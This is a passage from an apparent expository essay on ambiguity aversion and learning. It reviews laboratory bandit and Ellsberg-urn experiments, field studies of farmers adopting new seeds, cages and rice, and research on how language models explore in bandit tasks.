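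The combination is much more informative than the low indexes alone, because an impatient person would also have a low index but should pay less than others for information, since its benefits come later. The thesis found that risk aversion and simple random error did not fit the combination either.

But the high prices are evidence of ambiguity aversion only under some models of it. In the one-trial example, the maxmin agent would pay less than the Bayesian for a perfect test of the new arm. Anderson's prediction that ambiguity-averse agents pay more does hold for the farmer with one old seed and two new ones suited to different soils. Without a soil test, the maxmin farmer would plant the old seed, so he would pay up to the 0.55 that the right new seed adds. A Bayesian who considers the two soils equally likely would plant a new seed anyway, so he would pay only up to 0.50. The prediction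 depends on what the agent would do without the information, and on the assumption that knowing an arm's average removes what the agent dislikes.

If a dislike of ambiguity caused the errors, they should have grown when an arm's average was more uncertain. But the errors changed only with the horizon, not with the small changes Anderson made in the mean and variance.

Subjects who neglected learning would make errors like the one in the index. Suppose an arm's chance of paying 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its expected payoff is 0.5, while its Gittins index is about 0.70 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.87 at 0.99. A subject who ignored learning would report 0.5 in both cases, so the error would grow from 0.20 to 0.37 as the future became more important. Neglecting learning wouldn't explain the high prices, but people may well get the two answers wrong for different reasons.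 Anderson concluded that ambiguity aversion is a likely cause of the poor play, along with the mental shortcuts people use to solve a hard problem.

### Paying to practise

Anderson inferred ambiguity aversion from the bandit answers. Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, measured it separately, about a month before their main experiment. Subjects made five choices, each between two bets with the same two prizes. One bet used a bag with five blue and five yellow chips, and the other used a bag with ten chips in an unknown mix. The known bag cost $0.50 more. Subjects chose the winning colour, so they had little reason to think that the unknown bag was stacked against them. Their ambiguity-aversion score was the number of times they paid for the known bag. About two-thirds paid at least once. A similar set of four choices between safer and riskier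 bets measured risk aversion.

Seventy-two subjects came back for a game of 25 rounds. They started with a poor technology and could switch once, permanently, to a better one. The computer ran whichever technology was in use and gradually learned how to run both, so subjects decided only when to switch. Switching at once was the worst choice, because the computer hadn't yet learned enough. Switching in round 8 was best and earned about $20, compared with about $9 for never switching. Subjects didn't know how earnings depended on when they switched, but they could practise as often as they liked for $0.50 a game.

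Subjects who were more ambiguity-averse practised more, with a raw correlation of 0.21. In a regression that also included risk aversion, subjects were about 6 percentage points less likely to practise just once and 4 points more likely to practise twice for each extra payment they made to avoid ambiguity.

In Engle-Warnick and Laszlo's regression, more ambiguity-averse subjects practised more (coefficient 0.192) and more risk-averse subjects practised less (−0.207), with both effects significant at the 5 per cent level. Yet they summarise their finding as ambiguity preferences, "but not risk preferences", predicting behaviour. The opposite effects are arguably better evidence that the two attitudes are distinct than a null result for risk would have been.

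The practice games paid nothing, so the subjects were buying information, as Anderson's subjects were when they named a price for an arm's true average. They could learn without taking an uncertain payoff, which a bandit would have required. The result therefore does not show that ambiguity-averse people explore more, and the same people might have avoided an unfamiliar arm in a bandit.

The link between the two sessions could also arise simply because some people don't care about 50 cents. Both the score and the amount of practice count how often someone paid 50 cents to reduce uncertainty, so these people would score high on both. Practice didn't obviously raise earnings. After a correction for the skewed distribution of earnings, the few subjects who practised four times earned about $5 or $6 less than those who never practised. Ambiguity aversion had no clear effect on earnings.

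In Jamison and Karlan's *When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (2008), information did harm. The 124 subjects first answered Ellsberg-type questions, with 50, 45 or 40 red balls out of 100 in the known urn. Most then stayed for an auction between pairs of bidders. Each bidder had a private valuation of an imaginary artwork, and the higher bidder won it and kept the difference between their valuation and their bid. Before playing, subjects said whether they preferred both bidders to see both valuations or each to see only their own, and how much this was worth to them.

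Bidders with similar valuations earn more when they don't know each other's valuations. If an artwork is worth 65 to both bidders and both know it, each has a reason to outbid the other until neither makes a profit. A bidder who doesn't know the rival's valuation bids less and keeps some profit. In the experiment, average profits were 5.91 when bidders saw both valuations and 8.04 when they didn't. Yet 72 of the 105 players in the profit data had asked to see them.

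Ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to want the valuations revealed, even after controlling for risk aversion. The correlation was 0.234, so ambiguity aversion accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in this preference. Subjects who rounded their bids to multiples of 5 or 10 also tended to want the information. Jamison and Karlan suggest that ambiguity aversion may partly be "thought-aversion", since a bidder who can see the rival's valuation has less to work out. Thought-aversion would be a different reason for wanting information than the dislike of unknown probabilities in the models, but the two would look alike in this experiment.

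### Avoiding the unfamiliar and chasing change

Someone can dislike options they know little about and still look for new opportunities. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, separated these motives using choices by 62 people, which they had first analysed in 2011. The participants played a six-armed bandit. Three blue arms paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss francs, and three red arms paid 2, 0 or −2. On each trial, there was a 1/16 chance that all the blue arms would change at once and a 1/4 chance that all the red arms would. These changes came without notice and turned good arms bad or bad ones good.

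This creates two kinds of uncertainty. A player may know little about an arm because they have few recent results from it. Or they may suspect that an arm they used to know has just changed. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts gave each arm a score based on its estimated payoff Q. Write u for the uncertainty of that estimate and j for the estimated probability that arms of the colour just played have changed. Their combined model scores the arm just played at

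Q − u − j,

and the other two arms of the same colour at

Q − u + j.

The player is more likely to choose arms with higher scores. Subtracting u makes the player avoid poorly known arms. The terms in j lead the player to choose the other arms of a colour when that colour seems to have changed.

The 2011 analysis found that subtracting u fitted the choices better than adding it. In the new analysis, a model with only the j terms fitted better than the model that subtracted u for 95 per cent of the participants, and a model combining the two fitted better than the j-only model for 82 per cent. The participants therefore seem to have avoided arms they knew little about while exploring after signs of change.

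In 500 simulated runs of the task, the combined model earned the most. Avoiding poorly known arms also earned more than seeking them out or ignoring this kind of uncertainty, so such avoidance is not always a mistake. The red arms change about once every four trials, so much of what a player learns about them goes out of date sooner than what a farmer learns about a seed.

The evidence for ambiguity aversion here is indirect, because the researchers inferred it from the equation that best fitted the data and had no separate Ellsberg-type measure. They did check that a habit of repeating choices could not explain the result. Other researchers, using bandits with stable payoffs, found that some people sought out the options they knew least about. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts think the potential losses in those tasks were too small to make people cautious. That is plausible, but learning about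 an arm is also more valuable when its payoffs are stable, which would also explain the finding.

Changing the horizon, or the number of choices left, is a more direct way to separate the value of learning from a taste for or against the unfamiliar. Robert Wilson and colleagues did this in 2014 with the horizon task. The player first makes four assigned plays on two slot machines, either two on each or three on one and one on the other, and then gets one free choice or six. With six choices left, people were more likely to start with the machine they had seen less, and their choices were also more random.

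The increase in choices of the less-known machine between the two horizons isolates the value of learning, because a fixed liking for unfamiliar machines would affect both horizons equally. Even with one choice left, a reluctance to pick the less-known machine isn't clear evidence of ambiguity aversion. If that machine paid well on its only trial, a sensible player would attribute the result partly to luck and trust a good average from three trials more. The player could therefore avoid the less-known machine without disliking ambiguity.

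### Passing up a chance to learn

People may also fail to notice that they can learn from an uncertain option. Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, gave 99 Dutch students a choice between two bags of red and black chips. One contained equal numbers of each colour. Subjects filled the other blindfolded, from a box of 50 red and 50 black chips, so neither they nor the experimenter knew its contents. Subjects won €10 if they correctly guessed the colour of a drawn chip.

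Some subjects made a single bet. Others had to choose one bag for two bets, and they saw the first chip and returned it to the bag before placing the second bet. Seeing the first chip makes the uncertain bag more valuable, because the colour drawn first is more likely to come up again. With ten chips in the bag, the chance of drawing the same chip again is one in ten, and the overall chance of repeating the colour is 54.5 per cent. With four chips, the overall chance of repeating the colour is about 62 per cent.

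| Task | Subjects | Expected winnings, known bag | Expected winnings, uncertain bag | Chose the uncertain bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, 10 chips | 31 | €5 | €5 | 23% |
| Two bets, 10 chips | 33 | €10 | €10.45 | 39% |
| Two bets, 4 chips | 35 | €10 | €11.20 | 29% |

If the subjects understood the benefit and weighed it against a dislike of uncertainty, more of them should have chosen the uncertain bag when it held four chips, but slightly fewer did. Trautmann and Zeckhauser take this as a sign that people overlook the benefit. However, the groups were so small that a real increase of up to about 12 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. It may also not be obvious that people can learn more from a smaller bag.

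How the subjects used the information is better evidence. Of the 23 who chose the uncertain bag for two bets, nine then bet against the colour they had just seen. They seem to have believed that the other colour was due, which is the gambler's fallacy. In the ten-chip task, eight of the 13 who chose the uncertain bag bet correctly. At that rate, the second bet wins about 51 per cent of the time, so the chance to learn was worth about €0.10 to them instead of €0.45. A person who will misuse the first draw gains little by choosing the uncertain bag, even if they don't dislike ambiguity. In later experiments, explaining the best strategy to subjects hardly helped.

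### Sampling before a bet

Georgalos and Hey (2019), in the unfinished draft *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, tested Epstein and Ji's prediction that a little ambiguity lengthens sampling and a lot prevents it. In each of 20 rounds, 114 subjects in York chose which of two bags to bet on. One had equal numbers of red and blue tokens. The other had 100 tokens, with either 65 or 80 in one colour, and subjects knew the split but not which colour was more common. A correct bet paid £10. Before betting, subjects could watch a noisy signal of the more common colour for up to 60 seconds, at 2p or 4p per second. Each subject faced the same split and price in every round.

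Several results fit the theory. Subjects sampled in 64 per cent of rounds, and 11 of them never sampled. When they didn't sample, they chose the known bag 74 per cent of the time. When the bias was stronger, and the noise was raised to match, they waited for stronger evidence. But after sampling they still chose the known bag in 14 per cent of cases, which Epstein and Ji's agent never does. This happened about twice as often with the weaker bias, perhaps because those subjects had seen nothing that looked like evidence. Higher prices shortened sampling when the bias was strong but lengthened it when the bias was weak, although in theory they should always shorten it.

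Epstein and Ji's formulas allow us to compare subjects with a Bayesian who thinks both directions are equally likely. The table sets the £10 prize to 1 and measures the signal in minutes, as the experimental software did. The cut-off is the amount of ambiguity, ε, above which an agent should refuse to sample.

| Bias and price | Cut-off ε | Rounds with sampling | Bayesian's average time | Subjects' average time | Bayesian picks right colour | Subjects pick right colour |
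|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens, 2p | 0.29 | 64% | 17 s | 10 s | 75% | 63% |
| 15 tokens, 4p | 0.15 | 67% | 5 s | 15 s | 65% | 69% |
| 30 tokens, 2p | 0.73 | 53% | 35 s | 18 s | 94% | 81% |
| 30 tokens, 4p | 0.51 | 71% | 20 s | 14 s | 87% | 74% |

Sampling was most valuable with the strong bias and the low price, where only extreme ambiguity aversion would justify refusing it, yet that group sampled least. With 25 to 34 subjects per group, a few habitual refusers could account for this. The sampling times are harder to attribute to a few subjects. In three of the four groups, subjects stopped sooner than a Bayesian would have, whereas ambiguity aversion in this model makes an agent that samples at all wait for stronger evidence. The 60-second limit would cut short some of the Bayesian's longest samples, but not enough to close the gap. Boredom with waiting would explain the short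 samples, but not the overlong ones in the remaining group. Subjects' times ranged only from 10 to 18 seconds, compared with 5 to 35 for the Bayesian, which looks more like a rule of thumb that adjusts too little to the circumstances.

Georgalos and Hey nevertheless estimate that Epstein and Ji's model describes 53 per cent of the subjects who sampled and a Bayesian model the remaining 47 per cent. They estimate ε at 0.31 for the ambiguity-averse subjects. The formulas imply that an agent with that value wouldn't sample at all in either group with the weak bias, but subjects in those groups sampled about two-thirds of the time. The estimate also comes from fitting the model to the sampling data, so it isn't independent evidence that these people dislike ambiguity. The computer picked the direction of the bias at random before each round, and a subject who took this to mean even odds would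 have faced no ambiguity about the direction.

### Error and suspicion

Miscalculation has the most support of the rival explanations. It accounts for why people bet against the evidence in Trautmann and Zeckhauser's experiment and aimed their exploration poorly in Hudja and Woods's. *Be My Guinea Pig*, an experiment in which players could learn from one another's trials of a single uncertain arm, also found that people undervalue information. It attributes their errors partly to the pull of whatever stands out (salience) and to discomfort with evidence that conflicts with an earlier choice. But the players weren't simply confused, since when only one of them tried the arm in the first period, it was the player predicted by the theory at least 96 per cent of the time.

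Miscalculation and ambiguity aversion may not be fully separate explanations. In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, people who were indifferent to ambiguity could usually reduce a two-stage lottery to a single overall probability, while people who were sensitive to ambiguity almost always failed to. An unknown arm is a two-stage lottery, because chance determines first how good the arm is and then whether it pays. Trautmann and Zeckhauser's students could in principle have worked out the odds for a bag they had filled from a known box, so the bag strictly involved risk rather than ambiguity, but most of them still avoided it. A person who finds two-stage chances confusing might both dislike Ellsberg's unknown urn and overlook what a first draw reveals. A correlation between ambiguity aversion and poor experimentation would then not show that one causes the other.

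The Ellsberg measure may partly reflect subjects' suspicion. In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) points out that in the usual experiment someone, often the experimenter, knows what is in the unknown urn, so subjects may be applying the everyday caution that Al-Najjar and Weinstein described. When Chen had other subjects fill the urn, which removed the experimenter's advantage, people preferred the ambiguous bet to the one with known odds.

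Other attempts to remove suspicion have had mixed results. Chen cites an experiment by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker in which fellow subjects filled the urn and ambiguity aversion disappeared. But in one by Oechssler and Roomets, balls falling through a board of irregularly placed nails determined the contents, and most subjects still avoided the unknown bet. Chen suggests this was partly because the instructions stressed that the contents would be unpredictable. Trautmann and Zeckhauser's students had no one to suspect, and 77 per cent of those who made a single bet still chose the known bag. Suspicion probably strengthens the preference for known odds in some experiments, but it can't be the only cause.

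In a bandit, suspicion is hard to tell apart from a worst-case attitude. A subject who thinks the experimenter has chosen whichever composition hurts them most will value every arm as a maxmin agent does. But a worst-case attitude should appear whenever probabilities are unknown, including when they depend on soil or weather, while suspicion should appear only when an opponent could have set the odds. Chen also cites work by Li, Müller, Wakker and Wang that found no ambiguity aversion in decisions about a charity project in rural India or a treatment for severe disease. If that pattern is general, laboratory experiments with urns overstate how much people avoid unknown odds elsewhere.

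A bandit experiment could better distinguish ambiguity aversion from impatience and neglect of learning by making the familiar arm ambiguous too. Li's model predicts that this would make an ambiguity-averse person more willing to try the new arm, while the other two explanations give no reason to expect that.

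## Field studies of new technology

In farming, the familiar option is often ambiguous too. A farmer who has grown the same corn for thirty years may still be unable to estimate the probability of severe insect damage. A new seed that resists those insects is less familiar, but it removes that ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion should therefore slow the adoption of technology that adds ambiguity, but speed adoption when the technology removes it.

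Barham, Chavas and colleagues (2014), in *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption*, express this with the smooth ambiguity model. A farmer values each technology at

M − R_r − R_a,

where M is its average payoff, R_r is the cost to the farmer of its risk, and R_a is the most the farmer would pay to swap its unknown odds for known, average ones. The farmer adopts the new technology if this total is at least as high as for the old one. Greater ambiguity aversion raises R_a for any ambiguous technology, new or old, so its effect on adoption depends on which R_a rises more.

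Suppose conventional corn earns 1 in a year without corn borers and 0.6 in a year with them, and the chance of borers is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. A maxmin farmer values it at 0.80, and a Bayesian who uses the midpoint values it at 0.88. A resistant seed costs more but earns 0.85 with or without borers, so the maxmin farmer buys it and the Bayesian doesn't. The new seed removes the ambiguity about borers, but it can add ambiguity about its own earnings. If the farmers think it could earn anything from 0.75 to 0.95 on average, the maxmin farmer values it at 0.75 and keeps the conventional corn.

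### When the new crop is the doubtful one

Engle-Warnick, Escobal and Laszlo (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion as a Predictor of Technology Choice*, tested 160 farmers in seven rural communities in Peru. They measured ambiguity aversion by how many times out of five a farmer paid for the known bag, the same measure used in the laboratory experiment on paying to practise. The price was half a sol, about 15 US cents, and farmers paid it 2.35 times on average.

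In one of the five choices, both bets paid 26 soles whichever chip came out, so there was no uncertainty, and a farmer who paid just lost half a sol. The score therefore partly measures confusion, which matters in this sample because in five other choices farmers picked a plainly worse bet 1.8 times on average.

The researchers could use 133 farmers in their regressions, which controlled for risk attitude, age, sex, schooling, poverty, land, experience with the crop, technical assistance and distance from farm advisers and lenders, among other things. Ambiguity aversion didn't predict whether a farmer grew a modern variety of their main crop. Each extra payment was associated with about a 2 percentage point lower chance of doing so, which is within the margin of error. However, more ambiguity-averse farmers were less likely to grow more than one variety. Each extra payment was associated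 with a 10.5 point lower chance, or 9.2 points after controlling for picking worse bets.

Engle-Warnick and colleagues give more weight to the second result because farmers and surveyors can easily mislabel a variety as modern or traditional. They argue that ambiguity aversion would affect whether farmers grow several varieties only if some of those varieties were new. In doing so, they assume much of what they set out to test, and their figures make the argument doubtful, because growing several varieties was rarest where modern ones were most common. On the coast, 64 per cent of farmers grew a modern variety and 11 per cent grew more than one variety, compared with 20 and 53 per cent in the highlands. The title of the published version, Engle-Warnick, Escobal and Laszlo (2011), *Ambiguity Aversion and Portfolio Choice in Small-Scale Peruvian Farming*, suits the finding better.

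Ross, Santos and Capon (2012), in *Risk, ambiguity and the adoption of new technologies*, interviewed 66 of the 69 household heads in a village in Laos where farmers had traditionally grown sticky rice to eat. A Dutch development agency was promoting a non-sticky rice that local mills bought at a guaranteed price for noodles and beer. Ross and colleagues estimated the extra profit at roughly $200 per hectare, about a quarter of the country's yearly income per person.

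The study measured ambiguity attitudes by offering each farmer 11 choices between an urn with known odds and one with ten balls in an unknown mix. A yellow ball paid 20,000 kip, about a day's rural wage. The known odds fell from one choice to the next, and the point where a farmer switched to the unknown urn showed which known odds they considered equally good.

A farmer who switched at a 30 per cent chance was about 7 percentage points less likely to grow the new rice than one who switched at 55 per cent. If they did grow it, they gave it a share of their land about 10 points smaller, in a village where the average share was 36 per cent. These estimates control for age, sex, schooling, household size, land, visits from advisers and three measures of risk attitude. None of the risk measures predicted adoption.

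The figure for land is more informative than the one for adoption, because only 12 farmers hadn't yet grown the new rice and the statistical model assumes that the same factors, with the same weights, determine both whether farmers plant it and how much. Ambiguity aversion can't explain why the village as a whole was slow, since 53 per cent of the farmers valued the unknown urn above an even chance. At most, it helps explain why some farmers planted less than their neighbours.

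Distrust could produce the same pattern. The winning colour was always yellow, so a farmer who suspected the researchers of putting in few yellow balls would look ambiguity-averse. The same farmer might also doubt that a mill would honour its contract, although Ross and colleagues say no farmer raised this worry.

The claim that ambiguity aversion affects adoption and risk aversion doesn't may also be specific to small samples like these. *Uncertainty aversion and farmers' innovative seed adoption* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2023) found that among 705 wheat farmers in China, both were associated with less adoption of innovative seed, risk aversion more strongly.

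### When farmers can try a little

The theory of experimentation suggests that the size of the smallest possible trial should affect whether people adopt a technology. A farmer can try a new seed on one strip of land but can't buy part of a fish cage. *The Effects of Risk and Ambiguity Aversion on Technology Adoption* (Crentsil, Gschwandtner and Wahhaj, 2020) compared three technologies among 120 fish farmers in Ghana: a fast-growing strain of tilapia, feed that floats instead of sinking, and floating cages.

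For each technology, the researchers estimated how ambiguity aversion changed the chance that a farmer who hadn't yet adopted it would do so in a given year. The last column of the table shows the change for a farmer one standard deviation more ambiguity-averse than another, in a village where nobody in the sample had yet adopted the technology.

| Technology | Cost | Adopted by 2014 | Change in yearly chance of adoption |
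|---|---|---|---|
| Tilapia strain | 1.5 times the usual price of young fish | 75% | +4% (not significant) |
| Floating feed | 6 times the usual price of feed | 96% | +29% (not significant) |
| Floating cages | about $1,000 per cage | 58% | −35% |

The controls include risk aversion, age, schooling, experience, farm size, access to credit, contact with advisers, past weather shocks, region and use of the other two technologies. More risk-averse farmers adopted all three technologies sooner. Crentsil and colleagues expected this because each technology reduces a danger such as disease or predators. Cages can therefore reduce risk while adding ambiguity, at least for a farmer who has never used one.

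The association between ambiguity aversion and cage adoption also weakened as neighbours adopted cages, although this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimates imply that the association would vanish once about four other sampled farmers in the village had cages. Few villages can have reached that point, because the sample averaged only 3.5 farmers per village. Lwiza and Barkley (2025), in *Ambiguity aversion and the adoption of weather index-based insurance*, report a similar pattern in Uganda, where ambiguity aversion mattered less among farmers who knew more about the insurance.

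In two of the four Ghanaian regions, the estimates imply that no sampled farmer adopted cages. The result for cages must then come from the other 74 farmers, about 70 of whom had adopted them by 2014. If so, ambiguity aversion delayed adoption among these farmers but rarely prevented it.

The study's weak point is its measure of ambiguity aversion. Crentsil and colleagues asked farmers how much they would pay to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a bag for a prize of 100 cedis, once when they knew the mix of colours and once when they didn't, and used the difference as the measure. This game was hypothetical, whereas the choices used to measure risk attitudes could pay real money. Farmers offered only 7 cedis on average for the bet with the known mix, which gave at least an even chance of winning. In the real-money choices, the median farmer valued an even chance of 10 cedis at between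 4 and 5. Many farmers were probably saying how much cash they would hand over for a game rather than valuing the 100-cedi bet.

### Seed that removes a doubt

Barham and colleagues studied the adoption of genetically modified corn and soy by farmers in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Both crops came in versions that tolerate weedkiller, but only corn also came in versions that resist insects. Farmers can see weeds and know which fields will have them. Corn borers and rootworms are harder to spot and much harder to predict. The researchers therefore expected ambiguity aversion to speed the adoption of modified corn more than the adoption of modified soy.

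In 2010, 191 farmers played games for money. In each of 11 choices, a farmer took either a sure $10 or a bet that paid $20 on a red chip and less on a black one. Farmers made these choices first for a bag with an unknown mix of 100 chips, and then for a bag with 50 of each colour. The measure of ambiguity aversion was how much more cautious a farmer was with the unknown bag. Many farmers gave inconsistent answers, which left 121 for the corn analysis and 101 for soy.

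The farmers also reported when they first planted each modified crop. A corn farmer one standard deviation more ambiguity-averse than another was 50 per cent more likely to adopt the modified crop in a given year. For soy, the difference was 13 per cent and not statistically significant. These estimates control for age, sex, schooling, acreage, farming experience, whether farming was the main job, a memory test, the year and the local district.

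The corn result has the predicted sign, and it is the only result in these studies in which ambiguity aversion was clearly associated with faster adoption. The contrast with soy is less certain, because the soy estimate is so imprecise that the true association could be nearly as strong as the one estimated for corn. A direct test of the difference between the crops gives a p-value of 0.07, or 0.13 when the model also includes risk aversion. The corn result sometimes loses significance when the researchers score the games by the row where a farmer switched instead of by a risk coefficient.

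Barham and colleagues didn't ask which traits the farmers' corn had. In Wisconsin, 78 per cent of modified corn resisted insects in 2000 and 64 per cent in 2010, so some early adopters probably bought corn that tolerated weedkiller but didn't resist insects. The researchers say this makes their estimate conservative, which is true if their explanation is right. But without data on traits, the study can't show whether ambiguity-averse farmers chose insect resistance, the trait that is supposed to have attracted them.

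At least two other explanations could fit this result. Ambiguity-averse farmers may look for more information and so learn sooner that a new seed is good, much as ambiguity-averse laboratory subjects bought more practice. Barham and colleagues reject this explanation because it should have applied to soy as well, but the soy estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. Pessimism could also produce the result. Red chips always paid more than black ones, so a farmer who expected mostly black chips would look ambiguity-averse. If the same farmer also expected more insects than other farmers did, they would buy resistant seed early, even if they were a Bayesian with a single pessimistic prior. Letting farmers choose the winning colour, as in Peru, would have helped to separate pessimism from ambiguity aversion.

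Distrust might explain the Lao result, but here it would produce the opposite of the observed effect. A farmer who distrusted the researchers would presumably distrust seed dealers too, and would adopt later.

Crentsil and colleagues cite Elaine Liu's finding that more risk-averse farmers in China adopted insect-resistant cotton later, and suggest that those farmers feared the toxin the plant produces. American farmers could consult field trials, seed dealers and public advisers, so they may have had few doubts left about the new corn by the time they bought it. That would explain why the ambiguity the corn removed mattered more to them than any it added.

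### What adoption can't show

A farmer may plant a new seed as an experiment, or because someone else's experiment has convinced them. The American and Ghanaian surveys recorded the year of first use, which doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The Peruvian survey recorded the varieties grown over the previous year, so a farmer who had tried a modern variety and dropped it before then is recorded the same way as one who never tried. Of the American farmers who had planted modified corn by 2008 and were still growing corn, 97 per cent still used some modified seed, so if many of them began with a trial, almost all the trials succeeded.

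Waiting may also be a good way to learn. A Ghanaian farmer who lets a neighbour buy the first cage may end up just as well informed without risking $1,000, like the bandit agent with a free expert. Late adoption could then reflect a sensible use of what neighbours learn, but if every farmer in a village waits, none of them can learn this way.

The researchers also measured attitudes only once, after most of the decisions. In Laos this was about a year after the new rice arrived, but in the United States some farmers had first planted modified seed 14 years earlier. Barham and colleagues defend their approach by citing evidence that attitudes are stable over six months and two years. Those periods are much shorter, and the evidence concerns attitudes to risk, not ambiguity. A farmer who did well with a new crop may become more comfortable with unknown odds. That would produce the Lao result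 even if ambiguity aversion had no effect on adoption. It would not easily explain the American result, which would require experience with modified corn to make farmers more averse to ambiguity.

A deeper problem is that none of these studies measured how ambiguous each technology seemed to the farmers. Researchers can therefore explain either result by ambiguity aversion. If averse farmers adopt late, the technology was ambiguous, and if they adopt early, it removed ambiguity. Barham and colleagues at least had a reason, independent of their results, to expect a difference between corn and soy. Other results are harder to interpret. *Risk and ambiguity preferences and the adoption of new agricultural technologies*, a study in rural India, offered farmers hypothetical or experimental choices between familiar and drought-tolerant rice. Ambiguity-averse farmers were no more likely to keep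 the familiar seed, perhaps because their doubts about the new seed and about the next drought cancelled out, or perhaps because ambiguity aversion didn't matter.

Experiments can vary the ambiguity itself. *Ambiguity and technology adoption under index insurance* describes one with Ghanaian cocoa farmers, who could invest in fertiliser bundled with insurance against bad weather. Some knew the exact chance of bad weather and others didn't, and ambiguity greatly reduced investment. This is better causal evidence than a correlation with farmers' attitudes to ambiguity, but the investments were made in a game. A study of real adoption could ask farmers, before a new seed goes on sale, for the lowest and highest average yields they think plausible for it and for their old seed. Before seeing who planted what, researchers would then predict which farmers ambiguity aversion should make slower to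 adopt the new seed.

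## How AI systems explore

None of the field studies measured how uncertain each farmer was about the new seed. Researchers testing an AI system can control uncertainty directly, because they write all the information it receives about the options. They can also repeat the same choice hundreds of times, changing one word between tries. But most tests so far measure how well a model explores without identifying why it falls short.

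AI systems don't fit either the cautious or the optimistic picture well. Small language models strongly prefer the urn with known proportions in Ellsberg's problem. But when models explore too little in bandit problems, there are simpler explanations than ambiguity aversion. One of the strongest models of 2026 also explores unfamiliar environments about as efficiently as people do.

A language model can explore at two stages. During training, it produces many answers, and its developers reinforce the ones that score well. During use, its weights are normally fixed, so it learns only from the text in its context, such as its instructions and the results of its earlier choices. Bandit tests mostly concern the second stage.

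### Early failures on bandits

In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described a bandit problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, gave them the results so far, and asked for the next choice. In the harder of the two main problems, which ran for 100 rounds, one of five arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The only set-up that led to satisfactory exploration asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and gave it a summary of each arm's results instead of the raw history.

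Regret is not very informative over so few rounds. In this problem, choosing at random gives an average regret of 16, and never choosing the best arm gives a regret of 20. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also counted runs in which the model never chose the best arm in the second half, and looked for runs in which it was still choosing all the arms almost equally often at the end.

A greedy learner often fails in the first of these ways. Suppose it pulls each of the five arms once and then always takes the one with the highest average. The best arm pays nothing on its first pull 40 per cent of the time, and usually at least one of the other four pays on its first pull. The best arm's average then stays at zero while the other arm's stays above zero, so the learner never goes back. The learner abandons the best arm in this way in about 35 per cent of runs.

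GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is now far behind the frontier, so these results are mainly useful for the kinds of failure they uncovered. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examined three such failures. A greedy model settles on the best of the few arms it has tried. A model with frequency bias repeats whichever action appears most often in its history, even if its rewards have been low. A model with a "knowing-doing gap" works out the right action but takes a different one.

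All of these can leave a model playing a familiar arm for too long, as a maxmin agent would, but none of them is ambiguity aversion. A greedy model does not account for uncertainty about an arm, and a model that copies frequent actions may not be using the payoffs at all.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train models on reasoning the models had written themselves. The training increased exploration and narrowed the knowing-doing gap on bandits, contextual bandits (where the best arm depends on information given beforehand) and noughts and crosses. These results don't show why the models had explored too little, because training on reward would also weaken a real aversion to ambiguity if that aversion reduced the model's reward.

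Poor use of the history is another possible cause. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. The models were often bad at exploiting, which here means picking the best action from the data they were given. Even with help, they did worse than a simple linear regression. They were more useful for exploring when there were too many options to list and the options had meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest sensible ones to try.

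Some of the shortfall may come from how the model reports its choice rather than how it judges the arms. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that a language model has to express its choice in words, so it can give an invalid answer or one that the software misreads. Classical bandit algorithms don't have this problem. DORA adds exploration from outside the model, using a setting that rises from 0 to at most 40 during play and shifts the choices from exploring to exploiting.

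Some models seem to prefer uncertain options, which is close to the reverse of ambiguity aversion. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which found that most language models did worse than people at open-ended exploration because they relied too heavily on uncertainty, favouring the options they had tried least, and decided too soon. It also cites a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which models that reasoned before answering became more like people on simple bandits with stable payoffs. In more complex problems, these models still struggled to aim their exploration at what they needed to learn.

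### Names, signs and unfamiliar games

The labels on the arms do not affect an ordinary bandit algorithm, but *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that they do affect language models. When the labels seemed to indicate which action was good, the models explored less and exploited more. They did better if the labels were right and much worse if they were misleading.

A Bayesian with a strong prior would behave the same way. If a model has been given a lot of text about one drug, and the other drug's name sounds like a placebo, it has a reason not to try the other one. If this is a mistake, it comes from giving the name too much weight, which needn't involve ambiguity aversion.

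Austin and colleagues also found that negative rewards led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones. They suggest that models expect rewards on the scale that is usual in their training data. Suppose a model expects a reward of about 0.5 from a typical arm, and the first arm it tries gives 0.6. The model stays with that arm because the reward is higher than expected. If the experimenter subtracts 1 from every reward, the same arm gives −0.4. The model still expects about 0.5 from the untried arms, which is now too optimistic, so it switches to one of them.

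A maxmin agent that knew about the subtraction would make the same choices as before, because the value of every arm falls by 1. The effect of the sign therefore seems to come from the model's expectations rather than its attitude to ambiguity. However, people's attitudes to ambiguity can differ between gains and losses, and a model trained on human writing may have learned that difference.

Evidence from 2026 on whether AI models learn from experience is mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with practice, and the results suggested that they struggle to. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules players must discover by acting. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model beat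 the human baseline for action efficiency on 96 per cent of levels, and credits it with better exploration of unfamiliar environments.

That makes it hard to claim that capable models can't explore. But ARC-AGI-3 has no equivalent of the safe arm, because a player can't finish a game with unknown rules without exploring. A model could do very well on ARC-AGI-3 and still stay with a method it knows when it has the choice.

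### Ellsberg's urns again

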